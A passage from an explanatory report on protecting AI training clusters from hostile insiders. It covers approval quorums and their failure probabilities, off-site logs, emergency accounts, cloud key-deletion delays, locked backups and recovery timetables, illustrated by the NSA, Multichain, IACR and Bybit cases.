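One solution is to require an approver from another reporting line. For example, a research director's request to remove a cluster administrator might go to the security department. Outsiders are freer to refuse, but they know less about the system and may take longer to decide. According to the chapter, choosing auditors involves the same trade-off. A teammate can spot a well-disguised abuse that a stranger would miss, but may also be a friend of the person under review.

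An organization could also let approvers privately refer a request to a security or investigations team after approving it, so that an engineer who approved under pressure can still report it. This works better for requests to access data than for requests to control accounts, because a requester who controls accounts may lock out the investigators before they read the report. For the most dangerous actions, a compulsory delay between approval and execution would give investigators time to object, but it would also delay every legitimate change of the same kind.

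### Keeping the logs elsewhere

Reviews depend on records that the people under review cannot alter. Missing logs hampered the audit of the RubyGems incident. A cluster can copy its logs, as it produces them, to a system run by people outside the administrators' chain of command, such as the finance department or an outside auditor. The administrators could stop sending new entries, but they could not erase the old ones, and a sudden stop would warn anyone monitoring the copy.

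The new log keepers need their own staff and storage. They also gain some power, because logs can reveal secrets and the habits of individual employees. SP 800-53 has a further control for them that requires two people to approve deleting or moving audit records.

Logs may also lack detail. A record that an engineer opened a general-purpose session on a server does not show what the engineer did there. Barrett and colleagues write that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many systems for recording such sessions, and that even a full transcript can be hard to follow. Narrow tools also help with this problem, because each use leaves an entry describing one specific action.

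### The NSA's two-person rule

The US National Security Agency (NSA) promised a two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator's access, took classified documents in 2012 and 2013. General Keith Alexander, its director, said on television on 23 June 2013 that the agency was introducing a "two-man rule" for system administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). The Independent's *NSA to tighten security in wake of Edward Snowden leaks* reported that Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, said the rule required a colleague to accompany administrators whenever they accessed sensitive intelligence.

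In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of seven of the 40 security measures the NSA had begun after the leak. The auditors rated one of these, two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, as only partly in place. They found unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. Government Executive (2017) listed the rule among four measures the agency had implemented, but did not mention that the auditors had found it only partly in place.

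Two years later, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented the rule in its data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) still listed this failing among significant outstanding findings at the end of September 2022, more than nine years after Alexander's announcement.

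The 2016 audit blamed poor planning. The NSA had no detailed method for implementing the measures or judging when they were complete, and it reported some as complete after only partial progress. The agency replied that it had acted urgently after a serious breach and had greatly reduced its risks. The auditors agreed that it had reduced some risks.

The agency also struggled to limit the number of people with privileged access, and had not known how many there were. In 2013 it withdrew some users' rights and made them reapply with a justification, but the total then rose steadily. New work may explain part of the increase, and the published audit withholds the figures. The auditors wanted the approvers to follow consistent procedures.

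These findings show that a powerful agency with a strong motive could announce a two-person rule and leave it incomplete for years. They concern entry to equipment rooms, so they do not show whether software approval of administrators' commands works, and the public versions omit classified details. A board told that its AI company has such a rule should ask which systems it covers and who has tested it.

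### Delay, refusals and prevented incidents

Google's account gives no figures for how long approvals take, how often approvers refuse, or how many incidents the system has prevented. The NSA audits examined whether the agency had put its controls in place, and their public versions do not include such figures either.

The delay caused by requiring approval depends on which actions the rule covers. If each of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run had required a ten-minute wait for approval, the run would have been idle for roughly 70 more hours, or 5 per cent of the total time. A rule that covered only changes to administrators' access might apply a few times in the same period, and training would continue while people waited.

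An organisation can use the times in its approval log to measure how long requests wait. Refusal rates are harder to interpret, because a team that never refuses may be careless or may receive only sensible requests. Security staff can distinguish the two by submitting harmless test requests that an attentive approver should refuse, but a small test is weak evidence. Approvers who refuse all 20 test requests could still be missing 14 per cent of bad requests, because a team with that error rate would pass such a test about 5 per cent of the time.

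Prevented incidents are the hardest to count because an insider who knows that a colleague will see the request may never make it, leaving nothing in the log.

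## How many holders to require, and how quorums fail

A quorum rule lets any k of n named holders act together, whether they have shares of a key, cards for a hardware module or votes in an approval program. Any k holders who collude can seize whatever the quorum controls. If n − k + 1 holders are absent or unwilling, fewer than k remain and the quorum cannot act. In a 3-of-5 quorum, either failure takes three holders.

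The two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed group of holders, making seizure harder makes blocking easier. Only a larger group can make both harder. To withstand c colluding holders, an organisation needs a threshold k of at least c + 1. To keep working with m other holders missing, it needs at least c + m + 1 holders. Withstanding two colluders and two absentees therefore takes five holders and a threshold of three.

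### The odds of a blocked or captured quorum

Let p be the chance that a holder is unavailable or refuses when the others need them, and q the chance that a holder is corrupt. A corrupt holder may be dishonest, or an attacker may have obtained their share. If one holder's absence or corruption has no bearing on another's, the binomial distribution gives both risks:

P(blocked) = the sum, for j from n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

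P(seized) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. For a 2-of-3 quorum with p at 5 per cent, the chance that exactly two holders are missing is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125 per cent, and the chance that all three are missing is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. The quorum therefore fails to meet 0.725 per cent of the time.

The table uses p = 5 per cent and q = 1 per cent. Both values are illustrative.

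| Rule | Holders needed to seize | Holders needed to block | Chance of being blocked | Chance of being seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 0.00003% | 4.9% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 22.6% | About one in ten billion |

If any one of five people can act, someone will almost always be available, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that at least one of them is corrupt. Requiring all five makes collusion extremely unlikely, but more than a fifth of the time the group will be unable to act. A 3-of-5 rule carries less risk of collusion than 2-of-3 and is less likely to leave the group unable to act, but it means two more people to train, equip, and replace when they leave.

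The choice between 2-of-2 and 2-of-3 depends on how much harm each failure would do. Choosing 2-of-2 lowers the chance of a seizure by about 0.02 percentage points and raises the chance of a block by about 9 points, which is worthwhile only if a seizure would do at least 450 times as much harm as a block. Losing the cluster might be that much worse than a day's delay in changing an administrator's access, but it probably would not be that much worse than a block that left thousands of accelerators idle.

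The blocking figure applies each time the group has to act. A group that meets four times a year under a 5-of-5 rule has a 64 per cent chance of missing its quorum at least once that year, compared with about 0.5 per cent under 3-of-5. The seizure figure covers the whole period that the same people hold the shares. An organisation can measure p by calling the holders at random times, but it has no comparable way to measure q.

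*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) looks for the best threshold for an owner who fears both theft and losing access. In the model, raising the required fraction of signatures lowers the owner's chance of gathering enough of them at a rate set by a, and a thief's chance at a rate set by b. The best fraction is √((b − a)/ab). With the paper's illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 2.5, this is 0.77, between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5.

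An owner who moves the signatures into a safe should require more of them, because the safe makes each extra signature harder for a thief to get without making it harder for the owner to produce.

The model counts theft and lockout as equal losses, which suits bitcoin better than a training cluster. It also treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 quorums as equivalent because the fraction is the same, a simplification that Ray and Saraswathi acknowledge. But under the binomial formulas, with the table's values, a 4-of-6 quorum has a 0.22 per cent chance of a block, less than a third of the 2-of-3 figure, and its chance of seizure is about 2,000 times smaller.

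### When one cause affects several holders

All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. But one person or device might control all the shares, perhaps because one administrator manages every holder's laptop. If the chance of that is 0.5 per cent, it is about 500 times as likely as three holders in a 3-of-5 quorum being independently corrupt.

The total chance of seizure is then about 0.53 per cent for 2-of-3 and 0.50 per cent for 3-of-5. Even a 5-of-5 rule cannot bring it below 0.5 per cent. A single holder had a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, so recruiting five people would only halve the risk. More trustworthy holders would not help much either, because lowering q does not affect the shared cause.

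Absences also cluster, because a fire can keep everyone out of the same office and people on the same side of a dispute may all refuse to take part. At Ruby Central, several paid contributors quit over the same decision. A 0.5 per cent chance that all five holders are missing at once would raise the chance of a blocked 3-of-5 quorum from 0.12 to about 0.6 per cent.

### Spreading the shares

The two thresholds limit how many holders can safely depend on the same manager, building or other feature. A reviewer can count the shares that depend on each feature. If at least k shares depend on one feature, whoever controls that feature may be able to seize the quorum. If more than n − k do, losing the feature can block the quorum. Under 3-of-5, both limits allow at most two shares per feature, so the holders need at least three different managers and three different buildings. Under 2-of-3, no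 two holders can have the same manager or building.

Managers can replace holders as well as give them orders. A director who appoints three of the five holders can wait for vacancies and fill them with allies, and so may never need to corrupt anyone. Choosing holders from different departments gives some protection, but departments usually answer to the same chief executive, so holders with different employers are more independent.

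The devices that store or use the shares should also have different administrators and, where practical, different manufacturers. Otherwise a single faulty update could disable them all. AI systems used as approvers would have a similar weakness if they all ran on the same model.

Holders' locations are easier to check, but an organisation should consider travel as well as home offices, because five holders who live in different cities may all attend the same conference.

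Control of the holders' sign-in resets and recovery mailboxes should also be split among different people, or one identity administrator could take over the quorum.

Outside holders are more independent but often harder to reach. If two of the five holders work elsewhere and are each unavailable 15 per cent of the time, the chance that a 3-of-5 quorum is blocked rises from 0.12 to about 0.5 per cent. Outsiders may also want to be paid each time they are needed. *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* (2020), a paper on cryptocurrency wallets, observes that a party engaged to help recover lost funds is usually unwilling to bear the cost of frequent online work. A cluster operator could reserve outside holders for rare decisions, such as replacing the root administrator.

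A plain k-of-n rule also treats holders as interchangeable. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, study more general rules for combining credentials and prove that no useful rule is better than a genuinely different one in every situation. For example, requiring both of two credentials protects better against theft than requiring either one, but worse against loss. A designer therefore has to estimate how likely each credential is to be lost, leaked or stolen. Mouallem and Eyal also find that adding a few easily lost credentials to well-kept ones can make a cryptocurrency wallet far less likely to fail, if the rule accounts for the added credentials' weakness.

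A cluster operator might require any two of three engineers plus either of two outside officers. With the table's values, this rule has about a 1 per cent chance of a block and a 0.0006 per cent chance of seizure. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance that one person controls all three engineers' shares, the chance of seizure rises only to about 0.01 per cent, because that person still needs an outside officer. A 3-of-5 quorum whose shares all depended on one person would face the full 0.5 per cent chance of seizure.

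### Multichain's personal cloud account

Multichain ran a bridge, a service that locks cryptocurrency on one blockchain and issues equivalent tokens on another. Several computers, called nodes, jointly controlled the locked assets through multi-party computation, which let them use a key without assembling it in one place. The Singapore High Court judgment *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Faizal, 2024) records a customer's claim that Multichain's terms had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control".

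Chinese police detained the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, on 21 May 2023. His colleagues contacted the node operators and learned that the operators no longer had access. According to the company's statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could sign in to. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that the police had also taken his computers, phones and hardware wallets.

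Formally, several operators had to cooperate, but both thresholds appear to have been one in practice, because whoever controlled the cloud account could shut out the operators, and the team could not run the nodes without that account.

On 7 July 2023, more than US$127 million left the bridge. The customer, the Fantom Foundation, argued that this was possible because the chief executive had ultimate control over the assets, and said the company had publicly admitted this. The judge awarded Fantom about US$2.19 million but made no finding on whether the two Multichain companies were involved in the withdrawals. The companies had not taken part in the case, so the judge's account relies mainly on Fantom's.

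A cluster operator can check for the same weakness by listing, for each share, who owns the machine that holds it, whose name is on the account, and who can copy or shut down the machine. A stronger test is to have the holders try to complete a harmless action while the most powerful administrator's accounts are inactive. If they fail, the quorum depends on that administrator.

The comparison with cryptocurrency has limits. *Phoenix* (2021), a proposal for a safer cryptocurrency vault, points out that no authority can reverse a blockchain transfer, whereas a card company or a court can often undo an ordinary payment. A cluster's owner can also ask the cloud provider or a court to restore control, although the claim would be weaker if the account were in an executive's own name. The comparison fits stolen model weights better, because a provider or court may be unable to recover every copy.

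### An election nobody could read

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election in 2025 using Helios, a voting system that counts encrypted votes without decrypting each ballot. The three members of the election committee each held part of the key, and all three had to contribute before anyone could read the result.

Voting closed on 16 November. Two of these trustees supplied their part, but the third had irretrievably lost his private key, as Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The IACR declared the election void and scheduled a new one with the same candidates for 21 November to 20 December.

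The association had chosen a 3-of-3 rule so that no two trustees could collude, but this meant that one careless trustee was enough to block the result. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

The IACR had used Helios every year since 2010, according to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a survey of electronic voting. If every election used the same rule, one unreadable result in 16 is roughly what we would expect if each trustee had a 2 per cent chance of losing their key. A single failure is weak evidence for that rate, but at 2 per cent, a 2-of-3 rule would fail only about once in 850 elections.

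The IACR said it would switch to 2-of-3 and give trustees clearer written procedures. Readers commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) objected that two trustees could now collude, and one proposed a 3-of-5 rule. Four trustees would be enough, because under a 3-of-4 rule no two could decrypt the votes by themselves, and the other three still could if one lost their key.

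Software can limit the choice of quorum rule. In *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the speakers said that Helios did not yet support such thresholds, though they believed some modified versions did. Before adopting a rule, a cluster operator should check that its system can enforce it.

The operator should also test whether every holder can still use their share, because losses build up unnoticed. Suppose each holder of a 3-of-5 key has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing their share. If nobody checks for ten years, there is a 4.6 per cent chance that at least three shares are lost, making the key unrecoverable. Checking every year and replacing missing shares reduces the ten-year risk to less than 0.1 per cent. Verifiable shares let the holders check without assembling the secret.

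Ray and Saraswathi suggest a different remedy for gradual losses, lowering the threshold after a set time. In their model, this is usually best when the owner's access decays, but the threshold should rise if a thief's chances grow much faster. A cluster operator that can replace lost shares does not need to lower its threshold.

The IACR could repeat its election with some embarrassment and a month's delay. If a company lost the only key to its checkpoints, it might have to repeat the training. Losing a share of a cloud root password is less serious, because the owner can usually reset the password. Two colluding election trustees could secretly read people's votes, but two administrators who seized a cluster would be much easier to notice.

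### Three signatures and one interface at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its reserves in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from that wallet. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

The signers used a web interface from an outside supplier, Safe. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the attackers compromised one Safe developer's computer and then altered the interface. The signers believed they were approving a routine internal transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet.

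Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. The security company Sygnia later traced the attack to Safe's systems and found no sign of an intrusion into Bybit's own, according to DL News. Because all the signers relied on the same interface, a fourth or fifth would probably have approved the same false request. Requiring more signers would have made the theft harder if the attackers had needed to break into each signer's device separately.

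The signers might have noticed the difference on the separate devices that held their keys, but Rivas and colleagues find that the information there would have been hard to interpret, and that Bybit had approved a similar-looking transaction before. They recommend devices that display requests in readable form. They also think that an internal service checking each transaction against fixed rules might have stopped the theft.

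A cluster operator can test its holders with a harmless request that looks different in the approval program and on an independent device. Holders who check only the program will miss the discrepancy. The device has to work out what the request would do from the request itself, since copying the program's description would repeat the error. A different team should maintain the device. An automatic check could also hold any request that would change the list of holders, whatever its description, until someone has examined it outside the approval program.

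Bybit's attackers were outsiders, whom investigators linked to North Korea. An insider who maintained a cluster's approval program would already have the access those attackers had to steal.

A blockchain carries out a transaction once it has enough valid signatures, and at Bybit the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves. A cluster operator can add a delay between approval and execution. It can also usually restore an administrator whom the holders removed by mistake, but it cannot undo the release of model weights. The delay helps only if someone uses it to check the request through a system that the first approvers did not rely on.

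## Regaining control after a lockout

Once an insider has locked out the other administrators, the organisation can use only the recovery routes that the insider cannot close. It has to prepare these routes in advance, because setting one up usually requires the administrative rights it has just lost.

### Emergency accounts

An emergency account, or break-glass account, is sealed and closely logged, for use when normal sign-in or approval fails. Microsoft recommends at least two for Entra ID, each with the Global Administrator role permanently active. If an account had to request the role, it could get stuck in the approval deadlock it is meant to resolve.

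Many companies sign people in to Entra ID through their own identity provider. If that provider fails, no one can sign in to the accounts that rely on it, so the emergency accounts should exist only in Microsoft's cloud. They also need a different sign-in method from the one everyday administrators use. If those administrators use a phone app, the emergency accounts could use hardware security keys, small devices that the user connects to the computer. Microsoft also advises customers to exempt the emergency accounts from rules that could block a sign-in and from automatic removal for lack of use.

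The security keys belong in fireproof safes in separate places, where several authorised people can reach them. A company can instead give each administrator a personal emergency account. The company can then see who used each account, and administrators can work remotely, but there are more top-level credentials to guard and to collect when people leave.

Every use of an emergency account should alert the other administrators. They should then review what the person did and whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. Microsoft advises customers to test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes. In a drill, staff sign in, perform an administrative task, check that the alert arrives and update the list of people allowed to use the account. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation that skips the tests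 may find out in a crisis that its credentials have expired or that someone has disabled the accounts.

The same guidance recommends replacing the credentials every 90 days, while the Australian Signals Directorate's *Enterprise users* recommends passwords that never expire. An organisation can follow both by having staff change the password every 90 days and setting it not to expire automatically.

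### A careless emergency account

If one administrator creates both emergency accounts, registers both keys, knows both safe combinations and manages the mailbox that receives the alerts, the company has given that person two more ways to take over everything, through accounts that aren't in their name.

Dividing these tasks removes most of the danger. One person can hold the combination to the safe and another the PIN for the key inside it, and the alerts can go to someone outside the IT department. Both holders then have to be reachable at night, and a forgotten PIN makes the key useless. The second account should therefore have a different pair of holders.

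Emergency accounts protect better against accidents than against a hostile Global Administrator, who can remove them like any other account. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the ransomware group Akira deletes administrator accounts before it encrypts a victim's data. The sample alert in Microsoft's instructions covers only sign-ins, so deleting an emergency account would not trigger it. A second alert should cover any change to these accounts, and MITRE ATT&CK suggests watching for many account deletions in a short time.

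An alert does not restore access, so the organisation also needs an emergency credential in another system, such as the login for a cloud root user whose recovery mailbox and phone the identity administrator cannot access.

### Waiting periods for encryption keys

The three largest cloud providers delay the destruction of encryption keys and let customers cancel it in the meantime.

| Provider | Waiting period | Who can shorten it |
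|---|---|---|
| AWS | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default | Whoever schedules the deletion, unless a policy sets a minimum |
| Google Cloud | 24 hours to 120 days, 30 days by default | Nobody, once the key exists |
| Microsoft Azure | 7 to 90 days, 90 by default | Anyone with the right to purge keys, unless purge protection is on |

On AWS, nobody can use a master key while it awaits deletion, so scheduling the deletion already causes a lockout. Programs that obtained a working key earlier can continue until they need the master key again. A training job might run for hours and then fail when it tries to read or save a file. AWS logs the deletion request, and customers can set an alarm for any attempt to use the master key during the waiting period.

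Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* explains that customers choose the waiting period when they create a key, and that an organisation can enforce a minimum. Google Cloud does not let anyone change the period afterwards, so a hostile administrator cannot shorten it for an existing key.

Azure deletes keys in two steps. A deleted key stays recoverable until the retention period ends or someone purges it. Microsoft offers purge protection, which blocks early purging, but leaves it off by default. Once a customer turns it on, nobody can override it, "including Microsoft". Recovering a deleted key vault, the container that holds the keys, does not restore the access roles attached to it, so staff have to recreate them.

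San Francisco's lockout lasted twelve days, and Ruby Central did not notice its own for more than eleven days. A seven-day wait before a key is deleted would have run out in both cases, but a 30-day wait would not have. AWS lets customers enforce a minimum wait through a policy condition, but this helps only if the key administrators cannot edit the policy. Someone outside their control must also be able to cancel a deletion.

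### Storage that the root user cannot erase

AWS's storage service can lock a file until a chosen date, and *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for doing so. In compliance mode, no user, including the root user, can overwrite or delete the locked version before that date. Users with the right permission can extend the period, but nobody can shorten it. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the lock, so it doesn't protect against a storage administrator who has that permission.

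The company's backup service has the same two modes. After a customer turns on compliance mode, AWS allows a grace period of at least three days in which users can still remove the lock. Once the grace period ends, neither the root user nor AWS can remove the lock while the store contains backups.

Closing the whole account bypasses both locks after a delay. AWS keeps a closed account for 90 days and then deletes its contents, including locked data. Until then the customer can reopen the account by contacting support, but AWS must receive full payment of any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. A hostile root user could therefore destroy locked checkpoints if the owners didn't reopen the account within 90 days, or if they left a bill unpaid for the first 30.

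Staff who regain access should not assume that a missing checkpoint has been permanently deleted, because an ordinary delete request on a locked file only hides it. The request appears to succeed, but the locked version remains in storage.

A fixed date is hard to set for checkpoints because nobody knows exactly when a run will finish. With AWS's variable retention, the customer puts a hold on a file, and the retention period starts when someone releases the hold. If the period is 30 days in compliance mode, an administrator who released every hold would still have to wait 30 days to delete anything. AWS's legal holds have no such delay, since any user with the right permission can remove them at once.

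Locked storage also has drawbacks. If a company saved checkpoints at the rate of the Solar Open run, locking every one for 30 days would take about 425 terabytes, compared with 39 terabytes for locking one a day. Nobody can correct a mistaken setting, and AWS warns that a locked backup with no end date stays forever. Each locked checkpoint is also a copy of the model that a thief could steal and the company could not delete.

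### Backups under a separate administrator

A locked checkpoint is useless if someone destroys the key that decrypts it. AWS's logically air-gapped vault, a type of backup store, can avoid this. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, the vault always uses compliance mode, and AWS owns its encryption key by default, so the customer's administrators cannot delete the key. Some AI developers may not want their cloud provider to own the key to their model weights. They can use their own key, but then have to protect it themselves.

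The owners also need a way to reach the backups. In a scenario that AWS describes, an intruder gains root access to the backup account. The backups survive, but the owners have to go through customer support to get back into the account. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends a second organisation, with its own accounts and identity service, used only for recovery:

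1. An administrator appoints a team of approvers in the recovery organisation and links the team to the vault.
2. After a lockout, someone in a recovery account asks for access to the vault.
3. AWS notifies the approvers by email. If enough of them agree, the recovery account can restore the backups but cannot change or delete them.

The main account's administrator cannot unlink the team without the team's approval. AWS presents the arrangement as faster than working through support, but the approvers still have to see the email, which should not go to a mailbox that the identity administrator controls. The arrangement also depends on one AWS region, Northern Virginia, and on whoever administers the recovery organisation. That person can change the team's membership, so they should not also run the main organisation.

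To restart a cluster, staff need its configuration as well as a checkpoint. A company can keep the configuration as text files in a code repository and require a colleague to review every change. After a lockout, staff can compare the cluster with the last reviewed version to find what the insider altered, and use that version to rebuild. The recovery organisation should hold its own copy of the files, in case the insider also controls the repository.

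It should also hold copies of the logs. AWS can keep logging administrators' actions after someone closes the account, unless a user deleted the logging configuration first.

### When an administrator leaves

San Francisco and Ruby Central both lost control while removing an administrator. VandenBrink (2017), in *As Your Admin Walks Out the Door*, drew up a checklist after reports that a former administrator had wiped systems at Verelox, a Dutch hosting company. With Microsoft's advice and the needs of a quorum added, a departure from a training cluster would go as follows:

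1. List every credential the person holds or may know. The list should cover personal accounts, shared passwords, emergency keys, safe combinations, quorum shares, recovery phones and any AI agents working under the person's account. It should also cover the accounts that programs use, many of which, VandenBrink points out, the departing administrator probably created.
2. Have a colleague sign in with each credential the cluster depends on and complete a harmless task. Save a copy of the configuration where the departing administrator cannot reach it.
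3. Revoke all the person's access at once, including sessions that are already open. VandenBrink recommends doing this during the meeting with human resources.
4. Replace every shared secret. Programs need new random passwords, safes need new combinations, and the remaining quorum holders need new shares and must destroy the old ones. VandenBrink would also make all users change their passwords, because the administrator has probably reset many of them.
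5. Search for leftover accounts. These include unused accounts, accounts that nobody recognises and ordinary accounts that recently gained administrative rights. Scheduled tasks need checking as well.
6. Test the emergency accounts and update the list of people who may use them.

If an organisation revokes a departing administrator's access before testing whether anyone else can run the storage system, it may discover too late that nobody can. If it replaces the secrets before revoking access, the administrator may be able to read the new ones. Changing the passwords that programs use can also interrupt a training job, so staff should change them just after the job saves a checkpoint.

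People who resign usually give a few weeks' notice, during which they may still have administrative rights. Readers who responded to VandenBrink suggested withdrawing those rights on the day the person gives notice and treating them generously, for example by paying them for the notice period. A small team may struggle to do without the person's help so soon.

### Proving ownership from outside

If every internal route fails, the organisation has to convince a provider that it is the rightful owner. Google asks the claimant to prove control of the company's internet domain by adding a record to the domain's settings. The record can take up to 24 hours to become visible.

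A user who cannot reach the company's administrator can ask Google to make them one. Google first contacts the existing administrators and promotes the user only if those administrators are inactive and do not reply. This suits a company whose sole administrator has died or disappeared, but a hostile administrator can block the request by answering. Google also promotes only active accounts, so an administrator who has suspended everyone else's accounts may have already made this impossible.

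AWS users cannot always reset the root password by email. Some accounts in a larger organisation have no root credentials, so their users must ask the organisation's administrator to restore access, who may be the person who locked them out.

Because recovery depends so heavily on the domain, the identity administrator should not control the company's account with its domain registrar. The company should also avoid registering the domain through the cloud account it may need to recover. AWS may delete domains registered in a closed account after 30 days, even if the owner can still reopen the account. The company should also keep contracts, invoices, account numbers and a signed statement of who may act for it somewhere it can reach without signing in.

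If two people both seem to represent the customer, the provider may refuse to choose between them until a court decides, and may suspend the account in the meantime. A court can order an insider to hand over a credential or a provider to restore access, but the insider may refuse, as Childs did for nine days after his arrest, and no order can recover an encrypted checkpoint whose key no longer exists. If the provider is in another country, the owner may need a second order from a court there.

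### A recovery timetable

Suppose a company rents 1,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, or $3,000 an hour in total. Its training job saves a checkpoint every two hours, and the company copies one checkpoint a day to a locked vault under a separate administrator. Two officers together control the cloud root user, which the identity administrator cannot reach. An outside vendor hosts the identity system. One night the identity administrator disables everyone else's accounts. These figures and the times in the table are assumptions.

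| Hours after the lockout | Event | Training job |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | The daily checkpoint copy enters the locked vault | Running |
| 0 | The identity administrator disables the other accounts, deletes the emergency accounts and schedules a key for deletion | Running |
| 0.5 | An alert reaches the security officer | Running |
| 1 | Staff find that the emergency accounts no longer exist | Running |
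| 2 | The two officers sign in as the root user, withdraw the identity administrator's cloud rights and cancel the key deletion | Running |
| 3 | The security officer orders the job stopped | Stopped |
| 27 | The vendor accepts the company's proof of ownership and restores its control of the identity system | Idle |
| 43 | Staff finish replacing credentials and checking the configuration, then restart from the locked copy | Running, seven hours behind |

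The job continues at first because it already has the credentials it needs. If faults occurred as often per accelerator as in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of this size would have one about every 51 hours. The job would have roughly a 60 per cent chance of running for the first day without needing repairs.

From hour 2, the company can use the root user to stop the identity administrator from deleting backups, destroying keys or starting machines in the cloud, and to create temporary cloud accounts for the excluded colleagues. It cannot use the root user to repair the identity system. If the identity administrator had also controlled the root user's recovery mailbox, nobody could have frozen anything at hour 2, and the company could have relied only on the locked copies.

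The cluster's own storage holds newer checkpoints than the vault, but the insider may have altered them or the code that produced them. Restarting from the vault's locked copy loses four hours of training from before the lockout and three from after it. Even that copy could be bad if the insider tampered with the run earlier. Rhyne spent about a month preparing the New Jersey attack, so keeping daily copies for longer than a month gives investigators a better chance of finding one made before any tampering.

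The cost of the machines is the hourly price multiplied by the hours of idleness and repeated work:

$3,000 × (40 + 7) = $141,000

The same 47 hours would cost about $2.3 million on 16,384 accelerators, the number used in Meta's run. Neither sum includes salaries, the investigation or the effect of finishing the model late.

### Stopping a job before control is certain

Twenty-four hours before it regained the identity system, the company in the example stopped a job that appeared to be training normally. It had reason to, because the insider might have changed the job's code or credentials. The job could have overwritten checkpoints, spoiled the model or copied the weights to another machine. But the job's next 40 hours of training might also have been sound.

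Let p be the chance that the job is doing harm, D the cost of the harm that stopping it would prevent, and V the value of the training it would otherwise complete. Stopping is the better choice if

p × D > (1 − p) × V

In the example, V is $120,000. If D is $5 million, also an assumed figure, the company should stop the job when it estimates the chance of harm at more than about 2.3 per cent. Few security officers would give a lower estimate after a deliberate lockout. If the lockout was accidental, caused by a lost key for example, the company could reasonably let the job run.

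It can also cut the cluster's outside connections and let the job continue, then discard the results if they prove unsound. This makes theft much harder, but the job could still damage any storage it can write to.

The company should decide before an incident who can stop and restart the training job. The training team has a strong reason to keep the job running, and the identity administrator may be the suspect, so a security officer who works in neither role is a better choice. The officer should be able to order a stop alone, because finding a second approver at night gives the insider more time. Restarting is more dangerous because it may run altered code, so the officer and an engineer from the training team should first have to agree that the checkpoint and configuration are sound.

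The officer needs a way to carry out the order without the identity system, for example through the two holders of the root credential or the staff who control the building's power. An officer could misuse this authority to hold up a colleague's project, which would cost $3,000 an hour in the example. The company could require a board member to confirm any stop longer than a day.

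## What frontier developers disclose and what standards ask

Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether the largest AI developers have recovery arrangements like these. The companies publish a lot about how they protect model weights from theft, but much less about who can remove an administrator's access or how long it would take to regain control of a cluster. Their documents also mix proposals for the industry with descriptions of their own practice, and outsiders have checked little of either.

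### Anthropic's two-party control

In July 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control over AI training, hosting and deployment, under which staff need a colleague's approval for access and receive it only for a limited time. It thought even new AI companies without large budgets could do this, and suggested that governments require it in their contracts with AI developers and cloud providers. Anthropic was still adopting the practice itself at the time.

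The proposal was broad enough to cover the scheduler, the identity provider and the key store. Anthropic's later plans for multi-party authorization were narrower. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. An October 2024 entry in the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2023) gives non-binding plans for a level of protection called ASL-3. The plans use multi-party authorization to remove permanent, high-privilege access to model weights. An employee would need a hardware sign-in device, a justification and a colleague's approval to get temporary access.

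Other parts of the plan would do more against lockouts, although Anthropic did not present them for that purpose. Staff would define all new production infrastructure in text files, and the security team would review changes to it. This would give the owners a reliable configuration to rebuild from. Anthropic also planned to keep its main security logs in one place and to hire outside experts to simulate insider attacks.

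By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the approval rule as existing practice. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series it expects to publish every three to six months, lists ten notable security controls. One requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights and "other sensitive resources". Another requires a new sign-in every hour for privileged cloud identities, the accounts with extensive rights over rented machines, which limits how long a thief can use stolen credentials.

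The public version does not define the other sensitive resources, and Anthropic redacted part of its note on the approval rule for public safety reasons. The public therefore cannot tell whether administrators need approval to remove a colleague's access, delete an encryption key or change the rule itself. Anthropic can reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker, but its board needs to know the answer because any of these actions could cause a lockout.

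### Administrators outside the threat model

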